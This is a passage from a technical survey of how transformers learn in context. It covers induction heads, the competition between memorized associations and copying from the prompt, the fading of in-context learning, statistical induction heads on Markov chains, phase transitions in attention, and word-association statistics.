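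Symmetric data let one coefficient replace all the separate strengths $\alpha_{ij}$ in the associative memory. The memory is then a multiple of the identity matrix, which links every vector to itself with equal strength. In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, the strengths grew at different rates. The first layer learned to attend to the previous character much faster at the first 64 positions than at later ones, probably because a trigger usually first appears early in the sequence. A single previous-item coefficient cannot describe this difference, and positions in real text are unlikely to be interchangeable either.

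## Competition between memorized associations and use of the context

In the model of Muşat and colleagues, every prompt has new items and labels, so there is nothing to memorize. In real text, many associations stay the same from one document to the next, so a transformer can either store them in its weights or copy them from an earlier mention in the same document. The training data strongly affects which of these it learns.

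Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied this competition with Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each prompt has eight image-label pairs followed by a query image. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so a 12-layer transformer could memorize the labels. In "bursty" prompts, it could also copy the query's label from the prompt, because the query's character appears in three of the eight pairs.

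After training, two tests told these strategies apart. The test of in-context learning used characters the model had never seen, with labels assigned at random. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters, but the query's character did not appear among the examples. Four properties of the training data improved in-context learning:

- *Burstiness*: a larger share of bursty prompts.
- *Many rare classes*: more characters, from 100 up to 12,800 (made by rotating and flipping images), so that each one appears less often.
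- *Changing labels*: several possible labels per character, with the same one used throughout any one prompt.
- *Variation within classes*: different drawings of a character instead of one repeated image.

The last result surprised Chan and colleagues because varied drawings also make it harder to match the query with an example. But the variation hampered memorization even more. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning*, a 2026 paper on a one-layer transformer designed as a transistor circuit, also found that 10 classes encouraged memorization and 100 encouraged in-context learning.

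In most of these experiments, models that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. The exception was a model trained on data in which each class's frequency was proportional to one divided by its rank, as is roughly true of words. It memorized the ten most common classes and still learned new ones from context. Architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned in context on such data.

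### From 19 coefficients to 28

Musat and colleagues (2026) derive some of these effects from equations for training. Each prompt is a list of blocks of tokens, and the model has to complete the last block. When each block has two tokens, this is the familiar task of recalling an item's label. With longer blocks, the model has to match several tokens in a row, and in other versions of the task it has to chain several lookups.

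Some tokens are common and form fixed pairs, such as salt with pepper or king with queen. Others are rare, and their vectors change too often during training for the model to memorize anything about them.

Swapping whole pairs, or the two members of a pair, throughout the data leaves it unchanged. Each block also has a random position offset, so only distances within a block carry information. The symmetry argument for the earlier model therefore applies here, with these swaps and shifts replacing rotations. A matrix can link a token to itself or to its partner. If it also linked salt to king, it would have to link salt equally strongly to queen and every other unrelated token, and such uniform links cancel because the token vectors sum to zero. In blocks of two, a matrix can also link a position to itself or to the previous one.

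These four elementary links determine the number of coefficients for a model with two layers and one head in each:

- The first attention layer has 4.
- The second has 16, because both the query and the key can use either a token's original vector or what the first layer fetched.
- The output layer has 8. It can apply either of the two token links to any of four stored vectors: the original, what each layer fetched, and the first-layer copy that the second layer fetched along with a token.

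There are 28 coefficients, whatever the model's width. The earlier model had 19, and the nine extra ones all come from the link between partners.

Musat and colleagues prove that these weights form an invariant subspace, but their evidence that training approaches it from other starting points is only experimental. The proof uses the population loss, orthogonal token vectors and merged key-query matrices. It also fixes the value matrices so that each head writes to its own part of the residual stream, which requires the width to double with every layer.

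The paper also extends the result to feed-forward layers, but that argument assumes that rotating a position vector and then applying the layer's nonlinear function gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. This is false for ReLU. Rotating (1, 0) by half a turn gives (−1, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, 0).

### Why the model memorizes pairs first

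Musat and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with four pairs and a query, and only four of the 28 coefficients grew much. Three were the previous-item, matching and output coefficients of an induction head. The fourth, here called the memorized-pair coefficient, lets the output layer predict the current token's partner directly from that token, without attention.

The memorized-pair coefficient is easy to learn. When all weights are near zero, its gradient is roughly the share of queries whose answer is their usual partner. The gradient of the induction head's output coefficient is about 1/9, because attention is spread evenly over nine tokens and only one of them is the right label. If 81% of answers are the usual partner, the memorized-pair coefficient initially grows about seven times faster than the output coefficient. The induction head's other two coefficients cannot grow until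 the output coefficient has grown.

By the same estimate, the two should start at about the same speed in the main experiment, where 90% of tokens are rare. But the memorized-pair coefficient levelled off well before the other three had grown much. Nobody has proved that this order holds for all data of this kind.

### How memorization weakens the gradient

Once the model has memorized the pairs, it makes few errors on the queries they answer, so these queries contribute little to the gradient for the induction head. Two frequencies determine how much is left. The rare-token frequency $f_r$ is the share of queries that are rare tokens. The variation frequency $f_v$ is the share of common queries whose answer in this prompt differs from their usual partner, as when "salt" is followed by "water". If both are 0.1, the queries divide as follows:

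| Query and answer | Share of queries | At 0.1 each | Memorized answer | Gradient for the induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | $f_r$ | 0.10 | None | Unchanged |
| Common token, usual partner | $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ | 0.81 | Right | Nearly zero |
| Common token, other answer | $(1-f_r)f_v$ | 0.09 | Wrong | Nearly unchanged |

The gradient for each query is proportional to the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and the memorized-pair coefficient adds 10 to the score of the usual partner. If the partner is the right answer, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.957, and only about 4% of the error remains. If the partner is wrong, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.001 to almost zero, so the error on that answer hardly changes. The model also makes a large error on the memorized token, but the induction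 head only affects the scores of tokens in the prompt, so this error matters to it only if the memorized token is in the prompt.

Adding up the queries that still contribute gives the factor

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v .$$

If both frequencies are 0.1, the induction head receives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, or about a fifth, of the gradient it would receive without memorized pairs. If both frequencies are zero, it receives none.

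Musat and colleagues prove this for a large vocabulary and a large memorized-pair coefficient, assuming the usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the prompt. The proof also requires the output coefficient to stay moderate, so the factor describes training before the induction head makes confident predictions. After that, queries with unusual answers matter more, because the induction head has to outweigh the memorized answer.

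### Burstiness and the other data properties

Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in the prompt, each copy contributes the same gradient to the induction head and the contributions of unrelated pairs average to zero, so the gradient is about $b$ times as large. With three copies and both frequencies at 0.1, the combined factor is $3 \times 0.19 = 0.57$.

This multiplication holds only when the relevant copies are a small part of a long prompt. All tokens share the same total attention, so adding copies eventually reduces the attention each one gets. The relative error is of order $b/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, so the theorem is accurate for three copies among 100 pairs. It is not precise for the bursty prompts of Chan and colleagues, which had three copies among eight pairs.

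The theory explains the four data properties to different degrees. It covers burstiness directly. Adding classes makes each class rarer, which resembles raising $f_r$, although the theory has only two kinds of token and the rare ones never recur. Musat and colleagues relate $f_v$ to variation within classes, but nothing in the equations represents different drawings of the same character, and $f_v$ is closer to the experiment with several labels per class.

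In this theory, both kinds of learning can also coexist, because common tokens drive memorization while rare tokens keep providing a gradient for the induction head. Reddy's three-coefficient model had already reproduced similar effects of the data.

### Tests with four coefficients

To check what the four coefficients do, Musat and colleagues deleted everything else from the trained model. Its training loss fell from 1.41 to 1.06, so the deleted weights had been doing more harm than good. They then kept even fewer coefficients:

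| Coefficients kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| The three of the induction head | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Memorized-pair only | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Removing any one of the three induction-head coefficients reduced in-context accuracy to 5% or less. This is strong evidence that the coefficients work as the theory describes.

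The in-weights column shows that the model answers only 22% of the questions about the memorized pairs correctly when the induction head is active, although it has memorized the pairs almost perfectly. The prompt in this test does not contain the answer, so the induction head probably copies wrong tokens that outweigh the memorized answer. A low score on such a test therefore does not show that a model has failed to store the associations.

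In another run, the researchers reset all the other weights to zero after every training step. The two abilities developed much as they did in ordinary training, so these four coefficients are enough to reproduce the competition. The main experiment used one random seed and a model of about 50,000 weights, with the theorem's fixed value matrices and orthogonal vectors already built in. This setup tests the reduction to four coefficients well, but provides only weak evidence about whether standard transformers approach the subspace.

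### Three possible induction heads

A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues studied which one forms when all tokens are rare, so that memorization cannot help. They trained only the seven coefficients that make up these three circuits. In each of several thousand runs, two of the matching coefficients started at random values between 0 and 0.6, and everything else started at zero.

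The circuit in layers 2 and 3 formed when its own matching coefficient started large. But a large initial coefficient for matching between layers 1 and 2 also favoured the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which does not use that coefficient. A likely reason is that it speeds up the growth of layer 1's previous-item coefficient, which is needed by both circuits that use layer 1.

The circuit in layers 1 and 2 usually won only when both matching coefficients started large, although it uses only one of them. The researchers suggest that the other coefficient strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which in turn holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. Plots of individual runs appear to support this, but the researchers do not derive it from the equations. The outcome is therefore hard to predict from the starting values, even with only seven coefficients.

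### Reading a circuit from trained weights

The coefficients can also help identify what a trained model has learned. Musat and colleagues trained five-layer models with about 32 million weights on a two-step lookup. For example, if the prompt contains "dog blue" and "blue seven", the answer to "dog" is "seven". The subspace for these models has 1,428 dimensions, a large reduction but still too many to interpret by eye.

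The algorithm first discards the part of the weights outside the subspace. It then repeatedly removes the coefficient whose removal raises the error least, until removing any more would push the error above a chosen limit. One model's accuracy was 93.8% after training, 95.3% with only the part of its weights inside the subspace, and 92.2% with only seven coefficients.

Four of the seven made up the expected circuit: one to look back one token, two to match, and one to produce the output. Alone, these four reached only 59.4%. The other three mainly reduce attention to irrelevant tokens, and a method that only identifies important heads would miss such details. In a second model, five coefficients reached 84.4%, compared with 90.6% for the whole model.

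The high accuracy inside the subspace is the best evidence that training ends near it in larger models. But these models learned an artificial task with 48 different tokens, and their width was chosen to fit the theory, so the result does not show that the same coefficients would describe a language model.

### In-context learning that fades

In these experiments, memorization comes first and delays in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the reverse order in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They repeated the Omniglot experiment with only bursty prompts and trained for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as before. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the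 decline in in-context learning.

Every training prompt contained the answer, so the model never needed to memorize anything. Deeper models also lost the ability to learn in context. More classes and moderately skewed class frequencies each slowed the decline. More drawings per class raised the peak of in-context learning but made the decline steeper.

A penalty on large weights prevented the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues (2023) trained their models. The penalty also helped when they applied it only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, where a model can store associations, but not when they applied it only to attention. Wider models lost the ability more slowly. They take these results as evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network. They did not test language models, and they suggest that the many rare words in text may be one reason nobody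 had reported such a decline in those models.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only model. Each prompt contains two labelled images of characters and a query. Suppose characters X and Y had the labels 24 and 25 throughout training, and a test prompt swaps them. If the query is X, in-context learning gives 25, while the label memorized in training is 24. The model first learned to answer 25 and later switched to 24.

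However, the model's final strategy was a hybrid, in which it found the memorized label among those in the prompt and copied it. When the right label was missing from the prompt, accuracy was barely above chance, so the model was not simply recalling the label.

The second layer does almost the same job in both strategies. Replacing the second layer in earlier versions of the model with the one from the end of training changed their behavior little. The switch between strategies happens in the first layer, where heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to the current one instead.

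Sharing a layer also helps in-context learning appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, training stalled for a long time, but it succeeded quickly when the final second layer was already in place. But if the hybrid had fully formed first, in-context learning never appeared.

Singh and colleagues (2025) summarize this in a small model with four vectors. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hybrid needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. If $E_{\text{context}}$ and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ are the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

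$$(E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \lambda\,\|a\|^2\|d\|^2 .$$

The vector $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, so in-context learning develops faster. But if $\mu$ is positive, a perfect in-context strategy still leaves a loss of $\mu E_{\text{hybrid}}$. Training therefore continues to improve $d$, and the last term then pushes $a$ back to zero.

The researchers designed this loss to produce fading, so the fading it produces is weak evidence for it. A better test is its prediction that in-context learning will last if it is as accurate as the hybrid ($\mu = 0$). They made matching easier by using the same drawing for the query and its example, and in-context learning persisted in both the small model and a 12-layer one.

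### Whether the 2026 theory accounts for fading

The theory of Musat and colleagues explains part of this. In the fading experiments, every class recurs with the same label, so $f_r$ and $f_v$ are both zero. Once a model has memorized the labels, the factor is zero too, and in-context learning receives almost no gradient. This fits the finding that in-context learning never appears after the hybrid has fully formed.

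But a zero gradient only stops a coefficient from growing and does not shrink an existing induction head, so something else must cause the fading, such as the advantage $\mu$ together with competition for the first layer. The theorem also assumes fixed value matrices, which would have to change if, as Singh and colleagues (2025) believe, the first layer learns to turn each label into a representation of its character.

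The order of learning probably differs because the amount to memorize differs. The two-layer model of Musat and colleagues had 16 common tokens, or eight pairs, whereas most of the fading experiments had between 1,600 and 12,800 image classes. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the number of pairs in the 2026 model.

Turnbull and Simon explain fading without competition between circuits. In their regression task, the training prompts use a limited set of task vectors $w$. The best predictor for these prompts infers which of the known vectors is in use. When this predictor is written as a polynomial in the prompt's numbers, the terms up to degree three nearly match a general regression method, and the higher-degree terms pull the answer towards the known vectors. A model that learns lower-degree terms first will therefore generalize for a while and then memorize. Their network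 with frozen features did this, even though it cannot form new circuits.

The higher terms depend on how far the set of task vectors departs from a Gaussian distribution. To test this in transformers, Turnbull and Simon held the number of training tasks at 256 and reduced one measure of that departure, the fourth-order cumulant. A partial reduction delayed memorization, and with the cumulant at zero, the transformer continued to generalize until training ended. Memorization therefore depends on more than the number of tasks. The result does not rule out competing circuits, because the same change could slow a circuit that memorizes.

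Fading may also depend on how much a model can store. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. With few processes, the model memorized them and never generalized well to new ones. With an intermediate number, it first generalized and later memorized. The generalizing phase lasted longer as the number approached an upper threshold, roughly quadrupling each time the distance to the threshold halved. The researchers expect generalization to last indefinitely above that threshold, because the model can no longer reliably store and retrieve the training processes.

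## Random Markov chains and the copying step

In most of the tasks so far, an item has a single correct continuation within a prompt. In text, a word can have several continuations, some more likely than others, so a model has to estimate their probabilities. Predicting a Markov chain is a simple version of this problem. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it, and a transition table lists these probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generate every training sequence from a new random table, so the model has to estimate the table from the prompt.

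### Three ways to predict the next symbol

Suppose a prompt reads B B A B B B A B A B B A. In its table, which the model does not see, B follows A with probability 0.9 and follows B with probability 0.5. The model could predict the next symbol in three ways:

1. *Uniform guessing* gives each symbol a probability of 0.5.
2. *In-context frequencies* ignore the order of the symbols. B makes up eight of the 12 symbols, so its probability is 0.67, whatever the last symbol is.
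3. *In-context transition counts* use only what followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt. B followed A all three times, and followed B four times out of eight.

Three out of three does not make B certain. If all tables are equally likely in advance, the best estimate is

$$\frac{c+1}{N+k},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier transitions from the current symbol, $c$ is the number of those that led to the symbol in question, and $k$ is the number of different symbols. This gives B a probability of 4/5 after A and 5/10 after B.

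| Method | Probability of B after A | Probability of B after B | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True table | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.131 |
| In-context frequencies | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.091 |
| In-context transition counts | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.013 |

The last column shows how far each method's expected loss is above the minimum, averaged over A and B in proportion to how often each occurs in a long sequence. Predicting with the frequencies is better than guessing on average, but worse after B.

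An induction head can compute the transition counts if its second layer spreads its attention evenly over every symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Averaging over those symbols gives the fraction of times each one came next. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head and construct weights that implement it with one head per layer.

### Models that go through all three

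Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three different symbols. At first, the models gave every symbol equal probability. Their loss then fell quickly to about the level of the frequency method, stayed near that level for a long time, and fell quickly again to close to the best possible value.

A model's loss can match a method's by coincidence, so the researchers also compared the models' full predictions with those of each method. On the plateau, the predictions were closest to the in-context frequencies, and after the second drop they were closest to the transition counts. The final attention patterns were those of an induction head. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the second drop came at different times. One-layer models never progressed beyond the in-context frequencies,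 even with eight times as much training.

The same thing happened when each symbol depended on the two before it. Models with three heads per layer first guessed uniformly, then used symbol frequencies, then counts based on one previous symbol, and finally counts based on two. Models with a single head per layer never reached the last stage.

The frequency stage may delay the final solution. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that frequencies carried no information, the models learned the transition counts much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. But the change also raised the average squared correlation between neighbouring symbols from about 1/6 to about 1/3, so part of the speed-up could come from a clearer signal.

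A small model may explain how the detour arises. It has a matrix for matching symbols, like the second layer of an induction head, and a list with one weight for each distance back in the sequence, like the first layer. All the entries start equal. For two symbols, Edelman and colleagues calculated that the first gradient step raises the matrix entries that match a symbol with itself about four times as much as those that match different symbols. The second layer therefore starts to improve at once.

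At the first step, the first layer's largest increase is for distance zero, the position itself, and the increases shrink smoothly with distance. In a sequence of 100 symbols, looking back one position gains 2% less than not looking back. If the matches are still nearly equal at this point, the model counts all symbols alike, which is the frequency method. Looking back one position grows fastest only at the second step, once the matching has begun to form. The three-coefficient models of the induction head have the same dependence between layers.

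However, the small model spends little or no time at the frequency stage when it is trained in full. The calculation therefore explains why training might lean towards frequencies, but it is weak evidence about why the transformers stay at that stage so long.

### Learning which position to look at

In a Markov chain, each position depends on the one just before it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) allow other arrangements in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. In their task, each position depends on at most one earlier position, called its parent. The arrangement of parents is the same in every prompt, but the transition table is new each time. For example, if every even position depends on the odd position just before it, the prompt is a list of input-output pairs. The model has to store the arrangement in its weights and estimate the table from the prompt.

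The researchers reduce a two-layer transformer to two trainable matrices. One sets how much each position attends to each earlier position, and the other sets how strongly each symbol matches every other symbol. They first train the position matrix with the symbol matrix frozen, then train the symbol matrix with the position matrix frozen. They prove that, for long sequences, nearly all of each position's attention ends up on its parent and the loss approaches its minimum. The trained model also works for transition tables unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare.

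The proof shows that the gradient measures how much one position reveals about another. For a position and its parent, it is proportional to

$$\sum_{s,s'}\frac{P(s,s')^2}{P(s)\,P(s')} - 1,$$

averaged over the tables. Here $P(s,s')$ is the probability that the parent has symbol $s$ and the position itself has symbol $s'$. The expression is zero if the two are independent. Any influence from another earlier position on this one has to pass through the parent, or through a common ancestor and then the parent, and information cannot increase along the way. The parent therefore always receives the largest gradient.

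The formula is easy to evaluate for a chain with two equally common symbols. Let half the prompts come from a table that repeats the last symbol with probability 0.9, and the other half from a table that switches with probability 0.9. The gradients for looking back are then proportional to these numbers:

| Distance | Mostly repeating | Mostly switching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
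| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Distance 1 gains the most weight, but distance 3 also gains some. Edelman and colleagues derived the same bias toward odd distances in their small model, and saw it in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. A single coefficient for the previous item doesn't capture this temporary pattern.

The staged training limits what the theorem proves. The symbol matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity, so each symbol already matches itself, and the gradient of the position matrix is proportional to that multiple. Nichani and colleagues therefore prove that the first layer can learn once some matching exists, but not that both layers would learn together from scratch. Their experiments partly fill this gap, since transformers with all their attention and output matrices trained together also learned the arrangement of parents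 in the first layer, for several arrangements.

### The copying step as two attention patterns

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. Their experiments therefore do not show how much data a model needs before it learns to look back one position. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study this question for the copying step alone. Each sequence in their task has $L$ random tokens, and the correct output at each position is the token before it, except at the first position, where it is the last token. A single attention layer learns the task.

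They write the attention matrix as a sum of two patterns,

$$G = c_{\text{uniform}}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_{\text{shift}}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Every entry of the matrix $\mathbf{1}$ is one, so the first term attends to every position equally. The matrix $S$ has a one wherever a position looks at the position before it and zeros elsewhere, so the second term copies from the previous position. With four tokens, $c_{\text{uniform}} = 0.4$ and $c_{\text{shift}} = 1.2$, each position puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on each of the other three.

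The symmetry of the task motivates this form, but the researchers assume it and don't prove that training must produce it. Softmax makes each row sum to one, which fixes $c_{\text{uniform}}$ at $1 - c_{\text{shift}}/\sqrt{L}$ and leaves one free coefficient. In linear attention, both coefficients are free, and if both are zero, the layer outputs zero.

Lavie and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to find which values of these coefficients are most probable after the model has seen $P$ training sequences, rather than following the coefficients through training. The weights have a prior distribution that favours small values, and combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution. The prior therefore favours attention patterns that need only small weights, while the data favour copying, and the influence of the data grows with $P$. When the model is very wide, the sequences are long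 and the noise is suitably scaled, the posterior concentrates on particular values of the coefficients.

### Order parameters and phase transitions

The way these values change with $P$ resembles a phase transition in physics, such as water boiling. Physicists describe the state of a large system with an order parameter, a number that distinguishes its phases. For water this can be the density, which drops suddenly at the boiling point. A transition with such a jump is called *first-order*. For iron, the order parameter is the magnetization, which shrinks continuously as the iron warms and reaches zero at a definite temperature. A continuous transition like this is called *second-order*.

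Two simple functions show where the difference comes from. Let $m$ be the order parameter, let the system settle at the lowest point of a function $F(m)$, and let $t$ be a quantity that one can vary, such as the temperature or the amount of data. A second-order transition occurs for

$$F(m) = \tfrac14 m^4 - \tfrac12 t\,m^2 .$$

The lowest point is at $m = 0$ when $t \le 0$ and at $m = \pm\sqrt{t}$ when $t > 0$. The order parameter grows quickly but without a jump, reaching size 0.1 at $t = 0.01$ and 0.2 at $t = 0.04$.

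A first-order transition occurs for

$$F(m) = \tfrac12 m^2(1-m^2)^2 - \tfrac12 t\,m^2 .$$

Near $t = 0$, this function has local minima at $m = 0$ and close to $m = \pm 1$. The minimum at $m = 0$ is the lowest when $t$ is just below 0, and the other two are lower when $t$ is just above 0, so $|m|$ jumps from 0 to about 1 as $t$ increases past 0.

As a second-order transition approaches, the bottom of the function flattens and random fluctuations in $m$ grow. This warning may be absent before a first-order transition, because the old low point can remain steep until another one becomes lower. Physicists call a fast change with no exact threshold a crossover. In a finite system, even true transitions are slightly blurred.

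In Lavie and colleagues' theory, the order parameters are the two attention coefficients, and $F$ corresponds to the negative log posterior probability.

### A jump for softmax, a gradual change for linear attention

The main experiments used sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five. With softmax attention, the theory predicts a first-order transition as the number of training sequences rises past about 300. The most probable pattern then changes from close to uniform attention to copying the previous token. The measured loss dropped sharply at about the same number of sequences.

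Linear attention starts from a different state because it can ignore the context altogether. The theory predicts a second-order transition to uniform attention at about 23 sequences. The description of the experiments puts this transition at about 100, but an appendix reports that attention starts to depart from zero at around 20, which fits the theory better. The shift coefficient then grows gradually. The theory predicts this change at around 322 sequences, and in the measurements copying began to replace uniform attention beyond about 400.

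This later change is a crossover rather than a second sharp transition because of a symmetry. Reversing the signs of both the whole attention matrix and the output weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Training breaks this symmetry by selecting one sign when uniform attention first appears. That also gives the shift coefficient a preferred sign, so there is no symmetry left to break at a second threshold.

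The theory also predicts that, for a fixed vocabulary, the data requirement is proportional to $L(\ln L)^2$ for softmax and to $L^{3/2}$ for copying with linear attention, where $L$ is the sequence length. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens multiplies the softmax requirement by about 5.8 and the linear-attention requirement by 8. At 25 tokens, the two requirements are nearly the same, so softmax has an advantage mainly in long sequences.

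Lavie and colleagues checked the predictions in two ways, with ten models for each amount of data. They trained models with Adam, a standard optimizer, and sampled models from the posterior by adding calibrated random noise to gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. Over a long enough run, this procedure visits sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The results of both methods closely matched the theory. The two patterns accounted for nearly all of the attention in the softmax models and in the linear models trained with Adam. The sampled linear models deviated somewhat during the crossover.

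The two checks are not fully independent, because the sampling started from the weights that Adam had found. Some of the linear models trained with Adam also got stuck at a higher loss, and the researchers left these out of the comparison. Selecting runs by their loss, rather than by their agreement with the theory, is reasonable for testing a posterior, but it means the published curves show the best runs instead of typical ones. All the softmax runs reached the lower loss, so this selection does not affect the jump.

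The task also gives the copying layer a correct answer at every position, whereas training does not directly reward copying in an induction head. The theory therefore explains when copying is worth learning from a given amount of data, but it leaves out the interaction between layers that delays learning in the first layer of a language model.

### More data is not the same as more training

The horizontal axis in these results is the number of training sequences. Each point on the curve comes from a separate set of models, trained to the end on its own dataset. The jump near 300 means that a softmax model trained on somewhat fewer sequences ends up attending almost uniformly, while one trained on somewhat more ends up copying. It does not show whether a model trained on 800 sequences learns to copy suddenly or gradually.

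Lavie and colleagues state that their posterior describes the favoured attention pattern "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it". Even so, they conclude that copying in softmax attention emerges without warning and that this limits how well developers can monitor new abilities. That conclusion holds when comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Monitoring a single run would require a theory of how a model changes during training. In such a run, a measure such as the first layer's weights might change before the loss does.

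A change can also be abrupt over training time but gradual over data. The merged linear attention layer of Zhang and colleagues, which learned a different task, had a long plateau in its training loss and then a sudden drop. In the theory of Lavie and colleagues, linear attention changes gradually with the data.

In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) analyse abrupt changes during training. Their two-layer transformer has to produce two outputs: the token two places before the last one, which needs only a fixed rule, and the answer that an induction head would give. Under gradient flow, the model learns part of the fixed rule first. After a plateau, the induction head emerges quickly, and then both parts converge. Wang and colleagues attribute the sharp change partly to how the output depends on the weights. Some weights affect it directly, while others enter through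 products of several small numbers and so start with much smaller gradients. The relative size of the two outputs in the loss also affects the timing.

### Heads that compete and then specialize

All the reductions of the copying step so far use a single head in the first layer. With several heads, training also has to determine which positions each head attends to. Nichani and colleagues found that, when each position has several parents, trained transformers assign one parent to each head. They left the training dynamics open, because an analysis would have to explain how heads that start out alike come to differ.

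*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) analyses this process in a one-layer model. In its main example, the next token depends on the 12 most recent positions, in three groups of four, and nearer groups have more influence. Unlike in the random chains of Edelman and colleagues, the rule is the same in every sequence, so the model can store all of it in its weights. The experiment is about how heads divide up positions, not about in-context learning itself.

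The three heads began with uniform attention. By step 60 they all attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300 one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The predictions improved in the same order, first resembling those of a model that could use only four positions, then eight, and finally all 12.

To explain this, Yüksel and colleagues study a regression version with one position in each group. They prove that if all heads start out identical, with at least a slight bias towards the most important position, they all converge to it. This is the competitive phase, in which the $h$ heads duplicate one another and each supplies $1/h$ of the required output.

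The softmax makes leaving this state slow. When a head has nearly all its attention on one position, changing its scores hardly changes its attention. With two positions and the same error signal, a head with 99% of its attention on one position shifts its attention about 640 times more slowly than a head that splits it evenly. Small differences between the heads can still grow, and eventually one head moves to the second most important position. The others make up for the output it no longer supplies. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the moving head reaches its new position, but only if it already leans toward that position, and only in simplified equations that assume the other heads adjust much faster.

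If the attention weights start at exactly zero, the heads stay identical and the model never learns more than one pattern. Identical heads form an invariant subspace, but ordinary training moves away from it because any small difference between the heads can grow. This is why the earlier reductions also need a proof that training approaches their subspaces. Muşat and colleagues can start their weights at zero without this problem because their model has only one head per layer.

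The amount of data affects the number of stages here too. With smaller training sets, the models that did best on new data had learned only the nearest groups. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that stopping training early can help when data are scarce, because it keeps the model from fitting weak influences it cannot estimate reliably. They did not measure how much data this would save.

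## Word associations learned from ordinary text

Most of the analyses so far begin with an invented data distribution. Another group takes its patterns from ordinary text by counting which words occur together. This idea was already in use before transformers in word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learns one vector per word using only how often words occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) cites a proof by Karkada and colleagues that such models learn the strongest eigenvectors of a normalized table of these counts. These eigenvectors play the same role as the principal components in linear regression.

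Language models also seem to start from simple counts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists more than ten papers that found that a model's predictions correlate strongly with the frequencies of short word sequences, especially early in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026), Im, Oh and colleagues derive which counts should appear in which weights.

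### Keeping only the leading terms

The model is an attention-only transformer that predicts the next word of real text. It has a residual stream, merged key-query matrices and a trained attention score for each distance between two positions. Each word's embedding has a one in that word's entry and zeros elsewhere, so every weight matrix is a table with one row and one column per word. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ trains all the weights together.

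If all weights start at zero, the model initially gives every word the same probability. The first training step changes only the output matrix, because the attention layers cannot learn until that matrix has begun to, as in the induction-head models of Muşat and colleagues and of Bietti and colleagues. The value matrices start to change at the second step. The key-query matrices start to change at the third, because their gradient contains both the output and the value matrices.

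After $s$ steps, each matrix is a sum of terms with different powers of $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, the term with the lowest power, called the leading term, should be the largest. Im and colleagues keep only this one:

| Matrix | First moves at | Leading term after $s$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Step 1 | $s\,\eta\,B$ |
| Value | Step 2 | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top$ |
| Key-query | Step 3 | $\left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,Q$ |

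The matrices $B$, $\Phi$ and $Q$ depend only on the text, so a single number describes how far each weight matrix has moved. After five steps with $\eta = 0.005$, these numbers are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002.

### The statistics of the text

The *bigram statistic* $B$ measures how often word $j$ comes directly after word $i$, compared with a uniform guess over the $M$ words in the vocabulary:

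$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac1M\right).$$

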